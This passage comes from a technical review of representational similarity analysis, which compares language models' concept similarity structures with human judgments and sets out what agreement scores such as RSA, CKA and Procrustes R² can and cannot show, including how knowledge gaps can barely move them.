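Even the highest correlation, 0.74, leaves 45% of the variation in R² unexplained. The researchers argue that the task requires both broad knowledge and the ability to apply it as instructed, which would explain why R² correlates well with tests of each. BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval correlate with each other at only 0.44, so they seem to measure partly different abilities.

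These correlations depend heavily on the wide range of ability in the sample, which includes models that can barely answer the question. They are much weaker evidence of whether one strong model has a more human similarity structure than another.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only frontier model in the study, scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers expected its R² to be roughly the highest a capable model could reach, but several open models with much lower benchmark scores had a higher R². The paper shows GPT-5.4's R² only as a line on a chart, without the number. Few if any other frontier models of 2026 seem to have a published score on this kind of test, so it is unclear whether the result is typical.

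GPT-5.4 almost certainly knows more about lions and banjos than Phi-3.5-mini does. A capable model could score lower because it compares the objects differently from people, perhaps by function while people judged the photographs by appearance. The wording of the question could also matter. Ku and colleagues warn that a model may fail a test because of the phrasing or the evaluation method, not because it lacks the ability. Testing GPT-5.4 with several prompts and on a second task would help separate these explanations. Until then, the result is a good reason not to use R² to measure how much a strong model knows.

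FastText, by contrast, had a surprisingly high R², even though it is tiny compared with the language models and can't follow instructions or answer questions. This seems hard to reconcile with its poor performance on the odd-one-out questions, where it scored only 30% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

The two scores measure different things, though. Procrustes R² depends mostly on the broad layout of the objects, such as the separation of animals from vehicles, which word statistics capture well. Predicting individual choices also requires finer distinctions. In addition, the researchers could read fastText's vectors directly, but had to infer each language model's structure from its answers to 35,000 prompts. This indirect method probably reduced some language models' measured agreement with people more than fastText's simplicity reduced its own.

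So a model can reach a high R² on these objects with far less knowledge than a modern language model has. Anyone who reports a high R² on them should include fastText as a baseline, which takes a few minutes to compute.

### Colours, notes and tastes

Sensations are a harder test for a system that learned from text than objects such as lions and banjos, which have plenty of facts written about them. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models' judgments correlated significantly with people's in all six domains.

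A correlation can be significant even when agreement is weak, but the models also reproduced two distinctive shapes found in human judgments. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see them as fairly similar, so their judgments arrange the colours in a circle. Musical notes form a spiral, because notes an octave apart sound alike. A model that had learned only the order of wavelengths or frequencies would have produced a straight line in both cases.

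Marjieh and colleagues interpret the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. If a model trained on text can recover the colour wheel, the text must contain enough information to do so. Failure to recover it would be weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a better model might still find it.

The argument works best for GPT-3, which learned from text alone. GPT-4 was also trained on images, and *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) links some of its advantage over GPT-3.5 to them. The result also doesn't show that the models worked out the structure of colour from indirect clues, because people have written at length about colour wheels and octaves, and a model could have learned the shape from those descriptions. This matters for predicting how a model will do on sensations that people rarely describe, but it hardly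 affects the question of coverage, since a person who learned about octaves from a book still knows about them.

### Do models converge on one structure?

Many of these models resemble both people and one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compared the similarity structures of 67 open base models, using their activations for the THINGS definitions. Models that named over 70% of the objects correctly had similar structures. Those that named fewer than half correctly differed from the more accurate models and from one another.

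Models whose structure was closer to that of Llama 3 70B did better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is higher than any of the correlations between benchmark scores and agreement with people, although the two studies used different models and tests. The correlation doesn't show that making a model's structure more like Llama's would improve its reasoning. Llama 3 70B was one of the strongest models in the set, and large models trained on a lot of good text would probably resemble it and do well on tests even if neither caused the other.

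Some papers have also found that models converge with sources other than people's judgments. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that models organise concepts much like WikiData, a large public database of facts and the links between them.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that the agreement extends well beyond language models. They argue that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common structure. In one study they cite, researchers matched words to pictures without any labelled pairs, using only the similarities within each set. This method can beat guessing only if the two sets have some structure in common. On a standard set of ten image categories, it classified 51% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

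There is a mathematical argument for why this might happen. It comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Suppose the world consists of events, and consider how much more often two of them occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two items appear together than expected by chance. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 2%, they appear together four times as often as the 0.5% expected by chance, and their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. Some common training methods push the inner product of two items' vectors towards the items' PMI. If text and pictures both recorded every event faithfully, the PMI values would be the same in each, and the two embeddings would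 differ only by a rotation. RSA would then show perfect agreement.

The weak point is the assumption that each medium records everything. Text often omits an object's colour, and a photograph doesn't show its price. Text-trained models make errors about colour, as we would expect if the assumption fails. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing does not record events at all. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese embeddings, even though there are no real dragons to cause the resemblance. They accept that the structure is shared but reject the claim that it is the fundamental structure of reality.

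The shared structure could also have a less exciting explanation, such as the algorithms that produce embeddings, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth that shaped all the available data. For language models, human influence is the obvious candidate. People wrote most of their training text, and different companies use much of the same text, so agreement among 67 models should not be counted as 67 independent findings.

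Some of the evidence for convergence is also weak. One study in the review found average correlations of 0.06 and 0.09 between word embeddings and brain responses to stories. Correlations that small can reflect a real relationship, but they leave nearly all of the structure unshared.

Models can have human concepts even if they learned them from people, as children learn many of theirs. But learning from human descriptions would limit how far we can extrapolate from a good score, because we should expect the match to be worst where those descriptions are sparse. A list of common objects with well-known names is a poor test of that. If models instead agree with people because the structure of the world leads most learners to similar concepts, they should also agree about things that nobody writes down.

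## What an agreement score can and cannot establish

A high agreement score directly supports only the claim that, for the items, task and group of people tested, the model orders the similarities nearly as people do. The agreement may not hold for other objects, for another task such as pair ratings, or for people unlike the crowd workers who judged THINGS. Here "nearly" means relative to the noise ceiling, and "orders" applies to a rank-based score such as RSA.

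People usually want to conclude more than an agreement score establishes, for example that the model has the same concepts as humans or will use them as a human would. Each conclusion needs further assumptions, and researchers have found cases where those assumptions fail.

### From structure to content

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us about the structure of the physical world but not what the things in it are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members has that structure under some relation. For example, if we pair a teaspoon with the Moon and a sneeze with the number seven, and call two things "close" when they belong to the same pair, the four things have the same structure as dog, cat, hammer and saw, with two short distances and four long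 ones.

A researcher could force a match between human and model similarity structures by freely choosing which items correspond and which relation counts as closeness. A well-run study fixes both. The items are labeled, so the model's "dog" has to be compared with people's "dog". This leaves only one of the about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways to match 128 items with 128 others. The researcher also chooses the distance measure, such as the cosine, before looking at the human data. With both fixed, the two structures could easily fail to match, so a match is informative.

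Newman's objection applies again when researchers compute a fitted score without held-out items, because a flexible enough regression in effect lets them choose whatever relation produces agreement.

Labels show which word produced each pattern in the model, but not what the pattern represents. Philosophers argued over this gap in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that the activation space of a neural network captures meaning, so that two concepts are similar if they are close together in it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this comparison works only within one space. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we would first have to know that the dimensions of our two spaces mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

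Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match if the distances between points do. They proposed correlating the distances, which is essentially RSA. They then trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four formats, and the researchers compared networks with different formats to species with different sense organs. Three formats encoded the light measured at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth gave only each sample's number in the list.

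Networks that received the same format but started from different random weights had distances that correlated above 0.87. Between networks trained on different light-based formats, the correlations were above 0.8 for all three formats. Some of that agreement was already in the inputs, since the decimal and bump formats correlated at nearly 1. But the binary format correlated with the other two at only about 0.6, so training brought the structures closer together. The list numbers were almost unrelated to the other formats, and networks trained on them agreed somewhat less with the rest. Even the list numbers carried some information about colour, because the list was in colour order.

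The experiment shows that two systems can be compared without first interpreting their dimensions. But every network had learned the same five colour names for the same samples, so any content they share may be due only to that training.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that a measure of similar meaning would be of little use even if we had one. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. A landscape with a tiger may be very similar to one without, yet an animal's survival can depend on telling them apart. They also argued that similarity does not carry over from words to sentences. "Cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because both are about felines. Leopards are similar to explosions in being dangerous, but "cat" is not similar to any part of "the explosion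 caused a lot of damage".

Their target was a theory of meaning, and a researcher can use RSA without believing that meaning consists of similarity. But the tiger example applies to AI systems too. A road with a child on it is similar in most respects to an empty road. A driving system could place the two as far apart as people do and still not treat the child as a reason to brake. The argument about sentences is a reason to test phrases such as "toy gun" directly rather than assume that a score for single words extends to them.

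### Matching without labels

If structure carries as much information as Laakso and Cottrell supposed, it should be possible to recover the labels from the distances alone. Brett Roads and Bradley Love tried this in 2020, as Ramidi and Scharp recount, with one set of embeddings from text and another from which things appear together in images and audio. They scored each candidate matching of the two sets by the rank correlation between the resulting distance matrices, as in RSA but without assuming which items correspond. The correct matching became easier to identify as the number of concepts grew. This makes sense, because each added concept has a distance to every other one, so a wrong matching has more chances to produce mismatched distances.

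Another study in Ramidi and Scharp's review gave a program the correct word-image pairs for some concepts. The program then matched two new words to two new images, using only their similarities to those known concepts. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trying every possible matching is feasible for ten items, which have about 3.6 million, but not for a hundred. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, one of the methods for larger sets, allows partial matches and looks for the weights *T* that minimise

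sum over all *i*, *j*, *k*, *l* of [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *E*(*k*, *l*)]² × *T*(*i*, *k*) × *T*(*j*, *l*)

Here *D* and *E* are the two distance matrices, and *T*(*i*, *k*) is how strongly item *i* in one set is matched with item *k* in the other. The sum is small if the distance between two items in one set is similar to the distance between their matches in the other. Genji Kawakita and colleagues used this method on similarity judgments of 93 colours. The similarity structure for people with typical colour vision aligned well with GPT-4's and less well with GPT-3.5's.

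Correctly matching items between humans and a model without using their labels is much stronger evidence of shared structure than a high correlation computed with the labels known. The correlation can be high because both systems separate animals from tools, but matching without labels requires each item to have a distinctive set of distances to the other items.

Label-free matching fails on symmetric structures. If the dog–cat and hammer–saw distances are equally short and the other four distances are equally long, 8 of the 24 possible matchings fit perfectly. Some of them match dog with hammer and cat with saw, so the distances can't show which pair is the animals. On a perfectly regular colour wheel with 12 evenly spaced hues, 24 matchings would fit, including one that swaps every colour with its opposite. Real colour judgments are less regular, partly because the most vivid yellow is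 much lighter than the most vivid blue, and these irregularities make label-free matching possible. When matching fails, the cause may be a symmetric item set rather than a difference between the systems.

Even a perfect match would not show that the shared structure is correct. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish the claim that systems share a structure from the claim that the structure represents the world accurately, and defend only the first. If people judge whales to be more like sharks than like cows, a model with the same distances will score higher than one that follows the biology. Agreement with people is therefore different from knowledge, although the two are often correlated.

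### From structure to mechanism

Two systems can have matching distances even if they respond to different features, as long as those features vary together in the chosen items. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that represents only how objects reflect light and another that represents only their shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs and light bulbs differ in both. On items like these, the two systems would have very similar distance matrices despite sharing no features.

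The researchers built such a case with an image classifier called VGG-16. They trained one copy on ordinary pictures from ten categories. For a second copy, they added a single coloured pixel to every picture, and the pixel's position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories the first copy represented as similar had pixels close together. The second copy learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and barely better than guessing without it.

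On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks. When the researchers chose pixel positions unrelated to the first network's distances, a network trained on those pictures also classified perfectly, but its RSA score with the first network was much lower. On pictures without the pixel, the scores were low in every case. So the high score came from the layout of the pixels.

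The researchers obtained similar results with brain recordings. Networks that relied on a small patch in the image matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. For human brain scans, they placed the patches for animate categories near one another and away from those for inanimate ones, and kept faces apart from bodies within the animate group. With this arrangement, the networks matched the scans as well as a normally trained network did, even though the researchers had not copied the brain's distances. Random positions led to a significantly lower score.

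The last result matters most for comparisons of concepts because most item sets have a similar hierarchy. Animals differ from tools in how they look, what they are made of, where people find them and which words appear near their names in text. A system that tracks any one of these differences will separate animals from tools. For example, fastText can do this using only nearby words.

Dujmović and colleagues deliberately built confounds into their experiments, and they acknowledge that the results don't show that confounds explain the scores in earlier studies. They still recommend RSA for testing an explicit hypothesis, such as "only brightness matters", by building a matrix from it and measuring how well that matrix fits the data. The problem they identify arises when both systems are complex and nobody knows which features either one uses. Holding out some of the items doesn't solve it,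 because the same features may be correlated in the held-out items too. A better test includes items that separate the features, such as a toy dog, which looks like an animal but is made like a household object.

Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, similarly argues, from the philosophy of science, that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain. The mechanism may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model has a concept, but it does matter for predicting what the model will do with unfamiliar items, where features that used to occur together may no longer do so.

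### How much one feature contributes

Removing a feature from a model and recomputing the score shows how much of the agreement depends on that feature. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) did this for concreteness, using 40 German nouns. Concreteness was also used to filter the THINGS list.

Forty students in Frankfurt each answered 247 odd-one-out questions, and together they covered each of the 9,880 possible triplets of nouns once. Each pair of nouns appeared in 38 triplets, and the researchers measured the pair's similarity as the share of those triplets in which people grouped the two together. They compared these similarities with five sets of word vectors.

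| Word vectors | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.51 |
| BERT large | 0.37 |
| BERT base | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 |

They then used regression to predict each vector from the noun's concreteness and subtracted the prediction to remove anything linearly related to concreteness. The correlations with people fell by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, whose correlation fell from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word length, word frequency or similarity of spelling changed each correlation by less than 7.6%.

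The title of the paper says that a concreteness effect "implicitly" drives the agreement, and the researchers conclude in the abstract that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Concreteness mattered more than any other property the researchers tested, but about four fifths of the average correlation remained after they removed it. The average loss is larger when measured as shared variation (the square of the correlation), at about 37%, but the concreteness ratings still don't explain most of the agreement. Concreteness itself could explain some of the rest, because the ratings were generated automatically and correlated at 0.86 with the students' own.

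The choice of nouns also made concreteness more important than usual. The researchers grouped a larger pool of nouns by meaning, picked the group in which concreteness varied most, and deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract nouns from it. Because the nouns differed less in other aspects of meaning, concreteness was one of the main ways to tell them apart. On THINGS, where every item is concrete, concreteness would probably explain much less, and the division between animate and inanimate objects would explain more. A score can depend heavily on one broad distinction in any item set, so it is worth removing the most obvious one and reporting the remaining agreement.

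### From structure to use

A similarity matrix describes how a system represents items, but the system's behavior also depends on how later steps use those representations. Two driving systems with identical internal representations of everything on the road would have an RSA score of 1, even if one brakes when it detects a pedestrian and the other sounds its horn.

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a general result of this kind about whether training a model on one task would change it in the same way as training it on another. Suppose a network can name 100 kinds of object, and one task uses the first 50 names while the other uses the last 50. Both tasks use the same internal representations, so the RSA score between them is 1, as is any other score that assigns 1 to identical representations.

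The network's last layer turns a representation *a* into a score for each name. When the network makes an error, training changes the weights of that layer by an amount proportional to the product of *a* and *e*, where *e* lists the error on each name. For two training examples, the overlap between the changes is

(*a* · *a*′) × (*e* · *e*′)

The first factor compares the representations, which are all that RSA can measure, and the second compares the errors. If each task allows only its own 50 names, the errors fall on different names, so *e* · *e*′ is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Training on one task then does not push the last layer in any direction that training on the other does, however similar the representations are. Sweeney's measure of this overlap, averaged over examples and scaled to run from 0 to 1, is therefore 0 while RSA is 1.

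The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, and it concerns two tasks on one network rather than a model and people. Sweeney accepts that similarity scores can be informative in practice. Across 30 pairs of tasks on small networks, CKA correlated at 0.77 with the overlap in the last layer and at 0.90 with a similar measure for the whole network. But in a test with Llama 3.1 8B that kept the prompts the same and changed only the answer word, a method based on activations picked the most useful training data 20% of the time, no better than guessing. A method that also used the errors was right 67% of the time.

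Even a perfect agreement score between a model and people does not show how the model will act on its concepts or how further training will change the model. Prompted answers reduce the first problem because they already reflect one way the model uses its concepts.

### What the distances do fix

These objections can make similarity structure seem nearly worthless, but the distances do determine a good deal. If they are ordinary (Euclidean) distances, a complete matrix fixes the positions of all the points except for rotation, reflection and shift. To see why, place the centre of the points at zero. The inner product of any two points then follows from the squared distances:

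*x*(*i*) · *x*(*j*) = −½ × [*d*²(*i*, *j*) − mean of row *i* − mean of row *j* + mean of the whole matrix]

Two sets of points with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

This matters because many later steps in a brain or a network are roughly linear readouts. A linear readout multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, for example to decide whether an item is an animal. If one system's points are a rotated copy of another's, rotating the weights in the same way gives the same outputs, so a linear readout can extract the same information about those items from either system. Schütt and colleagues describe a single linear readout as one projection of the geometry, whereas the full matrix captures what is available in all projections.

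Two items may be far apart in a direction where the signal is unreliable, so distances reflect usable information only after a transformation that makes the noise equal in all directions. This condition matters even more when there are many dimensions. With 4,096 numbers for each of 128 words, a linear readout can usually split the words in any way, including into those with an odd and an even number of letters. Systems then differ in how large the readout's weights have to be, and so in how easily noise would upset the result, which the distances also determine.

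The defence is compatible with the pixel experiments because the guarantee covers only the items in the matrix, not new ones. On pictures with the pixel, the two networks had similar distances, and a readout could distinguish the categories using either one. On pictures without the pixel, the distances changed and the second network could no longer classify anything.

It also requires the distances to be equal, which a high rank correlation does not establish. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that, in all three families of models it examined, the probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy rose to 1 as their similarity score did. But none of the language models tested on the 128 objects scored close to 1.

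### Reading a low score

The same study found that representations often supported nearly equal accuracy even when their similarity was low. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that abilities differ than a near-perfect score is that they match. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes two networks that compute the same function even though their distance matrices are negatively correlated.

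A staircase light with two switches gives a simple version. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. The first network records whether at least one switch is up and whether both are. The second records whether only the left one is up and whether only the right one is. Both can work out whether the light is on. These are the squared distances between the four positions of the switches:

| Positions compared | First network | Second network |
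|---|---|---|
| Both down, both up | 2 | 0 |
| Left up, right up | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible, even though the two networks would always give the same answer about the light. Each network has lost a distinction that does not affect the light: the first does not distinguish which switch is up when only one is, and the second does not distinguish both up from both down. Whether that counts as missing knowledge depends on whether the networks will have to answer questions about the switches.

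Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs can allow many networks to work equally well but have different similarity matrices. A network's matrix can also drift during training without any change in what the network does. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds the same in simple linear networks. RSA tracked what those networks computed only when the type of solution allowed just one similarity matrix. Otherwise, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not two networks computed the same function.

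Redundancy sometimes causes the unequal weighting that a fitted score can correct. Yamins and Nayebi note that a network may contain several copies of a feature. Nine copies of "is an animal" contribute nine times as much to every squared distance as one copy does. A linear readout can give each copy a ninth of the weight and produce the same output, but the RSA score may be very different. They show that a similarity matrix can be divided into a core that matters for the task and a remainder produced by redundancy. The remainder can dominate the score, and they describe ways to remove the remainder before comparing two systems.

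Features that are easy to learn can have the same effect as extra copies. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), some networks learned to compute whether sums of their inputs were odd or even. Two such networks looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simpler features.

Irrelevant variation in a model's features also lowers its agreement score. Suppose one feature separates animals from tools. It adds 1 to the squared distance between dog and hammer and nothing to the distance between dog and cat. If the model also has 100 features with random values and a variance of 1, they add about 200 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 28. This variation obscures the difference of 1, and the correlation with human similarity judgments falls to about zero. The model still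 has the original feature, and a readout that uses only that feature would separate animals from tools perfectly.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) makes a similar argument for a version of RSA that does not subtract the average distance. Its formula for the score under noise gives the average of the noiseless system's squared distances divided by their root mean square. This ratio usually stays well above zero however many items there are, so the formula does not support the paper's conclusion that noise makes the score shrink in proportion to the number of items. With this version of RSA, noise can hide a real match or make two unrelated structures look similar, so an ordinary correlation is easier to interpret.

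A score can also fall because two systems know different things about the same items. Fodor and Lepore called this the collateral information problem, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* traces it to individuals' different histories. A vet and someone who was once bitten by a dog may judge the similarity of dogs to other animals differently, although both know what a dog is. A language model that has read thousands of pages about dogs could differ from the average crowd worker because it knows more.

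The last possibility is poor elicitation, which may explain some of the low scores for the German nouns. Iaia and colleagues took the vectors for BERT and GPT-2 from before the first layer, which leaves out nearly all of what the networks compute, and averaged them when a word consisted of several pieces. They suggest that this extraction method may partly explain why they found no link between GPT-2 and concreteness, unlike an earlier study that used whole sentences and averaged over layers. GPT-2's score of 0.14, against 0.51 for the much simpler fastText, is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 contains less information about the nouns.

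Fitting weights can also reduce the influence of irrelevant variation if there are enough items to identify that variation. It would not help with the two switches, because no choice of weights for the first network separates "left up" from "right up". If the score stays low after reweighting and better elicitation, the model is more likely to lack the relevant knowledge, but a researcher would still have to ask it about the items directly to confirm this.

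## How a missing region of knowledge can leave the score unchanged

A model can lack most of what people know about a group of concepts and still get nearly the same agreement score. Items left out of the set can't affect the score, but a gap can be almost as hard to see when the set includes every item in the region.

### A tenth of the items, a hundredth of the pairs

If a model has a gap covering 185 of the foods among the 1,854 objects in THINGS, the gap contains a tenth of the items but a much smaller share of the pairs, because a pair lies inside it only if both items do. There are 185 × 184 / 2 = 17,020 such pairs out of 1,717,731, or 0.99%. A triplet lies inside the gap only if all three items do, which is true of 0.098% of the 1.06 billion triplets. In general, if a region contains a fraction *f* of the items, it contains about *f*² of the pairs and *f*³ of the triplets.

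The cost of the gap depends on where the model puts the items. Suppose it knows that all 185 are foods and places each at the right distance from everything else, but has no idea which foods are more alike. Given a tomato, a zucchini and milk, it guesses. We can represent this by replacing every distance between two of these foods with the average of those distances. The errors this introduces are uncorrelated with the model's own distances, so the squared (Pearson) correlation with people is simply the share of the variation that survives:

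*r*² = 1 − *p* × (variance of the distances inside the region) / (variance of all the distances)

Here *p* is the share of pairs inside the region. If the two variances are equal, *r*² is 0.990 and *r* is 0.995. Foods are probably more alike than objects in general, so the distances among them may vary less, which would make the loss even smaller.

Odd-one-out accuracy also barely changes. On THINGS, a perfect model matches about 68% of people's answers and a model that guesses matches 33%, so guessing on 0.098% of the triplets lowers a perfect model's accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error on the 68% noise ceiling is about one point, roughly thirty times that loss.

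Now suppose the model hasn't learned what the 185 words mean and places them at random among the other objects. This distorts every pair and triplet that includes at least one of these foods, which is 19% of pairs and 27% of triplets. If the random distances have the same average and spread as the real ones but are unrelated to them, the correlation falls to 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Accuracy could fall by up to 9 points.

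The same arithmetic for regions of other sizes, again assuming equal variances, gives these figures:

| Share of items in the region | Pairs inside | Triplets inside | *r* if the inside distances are averaged | *r* if the items are scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.25 |

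Missing knowledge therefore lowers the score noticeably when it scatters random errors across the whole set, but not when the errors are orderly or confined to one category such as food. A model that shuffled the distances among the 185 foods, putting zucchini beside milk and far from tomato, would get nearly all of those distances wrong. Its correlation would still be 0.990 if it kept the foods at the right distances from everything else.

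The first case favors the model by leaving the distances between foods and other objects intact. A model that represented milk and tomatoes only as foods would place them equally far from a cow, whereas people would presumably put milk closer. Averaging the foods' distances to each outside object changes another 18% of pairs. If the variance lost in those pairs is a tenth of the overall variance, *r* falls to 0.986, and if it is half, *r* falls to 0.95. So a gap is easier to detect when the missing region has many specific connections to things outside it.

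A model can also have the same gap everywhere. If we divide all of THINGS into ten regions of about 185 objects and replace the distances inside each region with their average, this affects about 10% of the pairs and 1% of the triplets. The correlation is still 0.95, and accuracy falls by about a third of a percentage point, even though the model's distances no longer show which objects within a region are most alike.

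### Categories without their contents

Published comparisons suggest that real scores also depend heavily on broad categories. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, 16 people judged the similarity of 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artificial objects. Image-recognition networks explained these judgments no better than models built from category labels.

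Zheng and colleagues expected that people would very likely pair two objects from the same category when the third came from another. Their set of 48 objects had one from each of 48 categories, so no triplet contained such a pair. Sense vectors predicted 49% of people's choices on random triplets from the full list but only 43% on the 48 objects. Guessing would predict 33%, so the vectors lost more than a third of their advantage over chance. Some of the drop may have another cause, because people probably agree less about triplets in which no two objects share a category.

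The THINGS data also include a case where finer knowledge did not raise the main score. The larger dataset from Hebart and colleagues improved predictions of similarity within categories, but accuracy on triplets from the whole list fell from 64.60% to 64.13%. The drop is too small to mean much, but anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the extra three million judgments had added nothing.

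Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found what looks like a systematic gap in knowledge in more than 40 language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item was. The researchers sorted each model's word vectors into 34 clusters, to match the number of human categories. At the best layer, the clusters matched the categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Word2vec and GloVe, two much older sets of word vectors, scored about the same.

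They then checked whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was, as people's typicality ratings would predict. For most models, the rank correlation between closeness and typicality was below 0.2. The highest correlation they highlight is 0.38, for the small model BERT.

These correlations probably understate what the models know. They come from vectors taken before the first layer, as in the study of German nouns, although the layer that best separated the categories gave even lower correlations. Similarity may also be an imperfect guide to typicality. In a comparable test by Zheng and colleagues, an embedding fitted to people's similarity judgments predicted typicality with a median correlation of only 0.55.

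*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested typicality in Italian by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". One sentence used the example that came most readily to people, and the other used the example that came least readily. The more examples people had given for a category, the less often models assigned the higher probability to the sentence with the typical one. If that holds generally, models are weakest within the categories where people make the most distinctions.

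Shani and colleagues also tracked the category score during the training of OLMo-7B. The score reached about 80% of its final value within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. The model presumably learned a great deal in the remaining four fifths of its training, but the match between its clusters and human categories improved only a little.

Some scores give more weight to close neighbours. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) explains that the usual linear CKA mainly measures broad structure, while a version with a narrow Gaussian kernel measures local structure. The kernel makes similarity drop off quickly with distance, so only nearby pairs contribute much. If a score counted only pairs within the same region, pairs among the 185 foods would make up a tenth of the total instead of a hundredth.

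### Features that barely move the distances

The missing knowledge can also be about one kind of property across many concepts, such as which things are poisonous. If the property contributes little to the distances between concepts, a model can lack this knowledge without lowering its score much. Networks weight properties very unequally, often for reasons unrelated to their importance.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* demonstrated this with small networks that received strings of 32 ones and zeros. Each network was trained to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings. However, according to *Representation biases*, a follow-up by the same group (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy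 feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

The imbalance is even greater in the squared distances. A yes-or-no feature that is equally often yes and no adds variance to them in proportion to the square of its own variance, so a feature with ten times the variance has a hundred times the influence. If these two features were the only ones, the squared distances of a network without the hard feature would correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that had both. This is coincidentally the same loss as in the case of the 185 foods.

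The networks largely matched this calculation. In RSA comparisons, networks trained on both jobs looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. *What shapes feature representations?* had already reported this pattern in 2020.

The researchers trace the bias partly to the order of learning, since networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, as with the staircase light.

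Frequency also matters and may be the most relevant factor for missing regions. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the networks learned both perfectly. A property that rarely appears in a language model's training text could therefore have little effect on the model's distances, even if the model has learned it well. A model that had never learned the property would then have a very similar matrix.

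The evidence comes mostly from small networks on artificial tasks, though Lampinen and colleagues cite similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data. The bias is also not universal. Some image-recognition networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

Their experiments also show how a model can exceed a noise ceiling despite a gap in its knowledge. Networks trained on hard tasks had representations less similar to one another's than to those of a network trained only on easy tasks. If these networks were human participants, the ceiling would be low, and a model that could do none of the hard tasks would exceed it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that apparent noise between individuals may include important knowledge that each represents differently.

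A weak feature counts for even less in CKA than in Procrustes R², since CKA gives more weight to the largest dimensions. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when noise of the same size replaces one dimension of an embedding. Let *s*(*k*) be that dimension's share of the total variance. Their results imply that, approximately,

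Procrustes R² = [1 − *s*(*k*)]²

CKA = 1 − *s*(*k*)² / (sum of the squared shares of all dimensions)

Suppose one dimension has 50% of the variance and ten others have 5% each. Scrambling one of the ten lowers Procrustes R² to 0.90 but CKA only to 0.99. If the model instead lacks that dimension, with no noise in its place, the scores are 0.95 and 0.995, so here too missing knowledge lowers the scores less than scrambled knowledge does.

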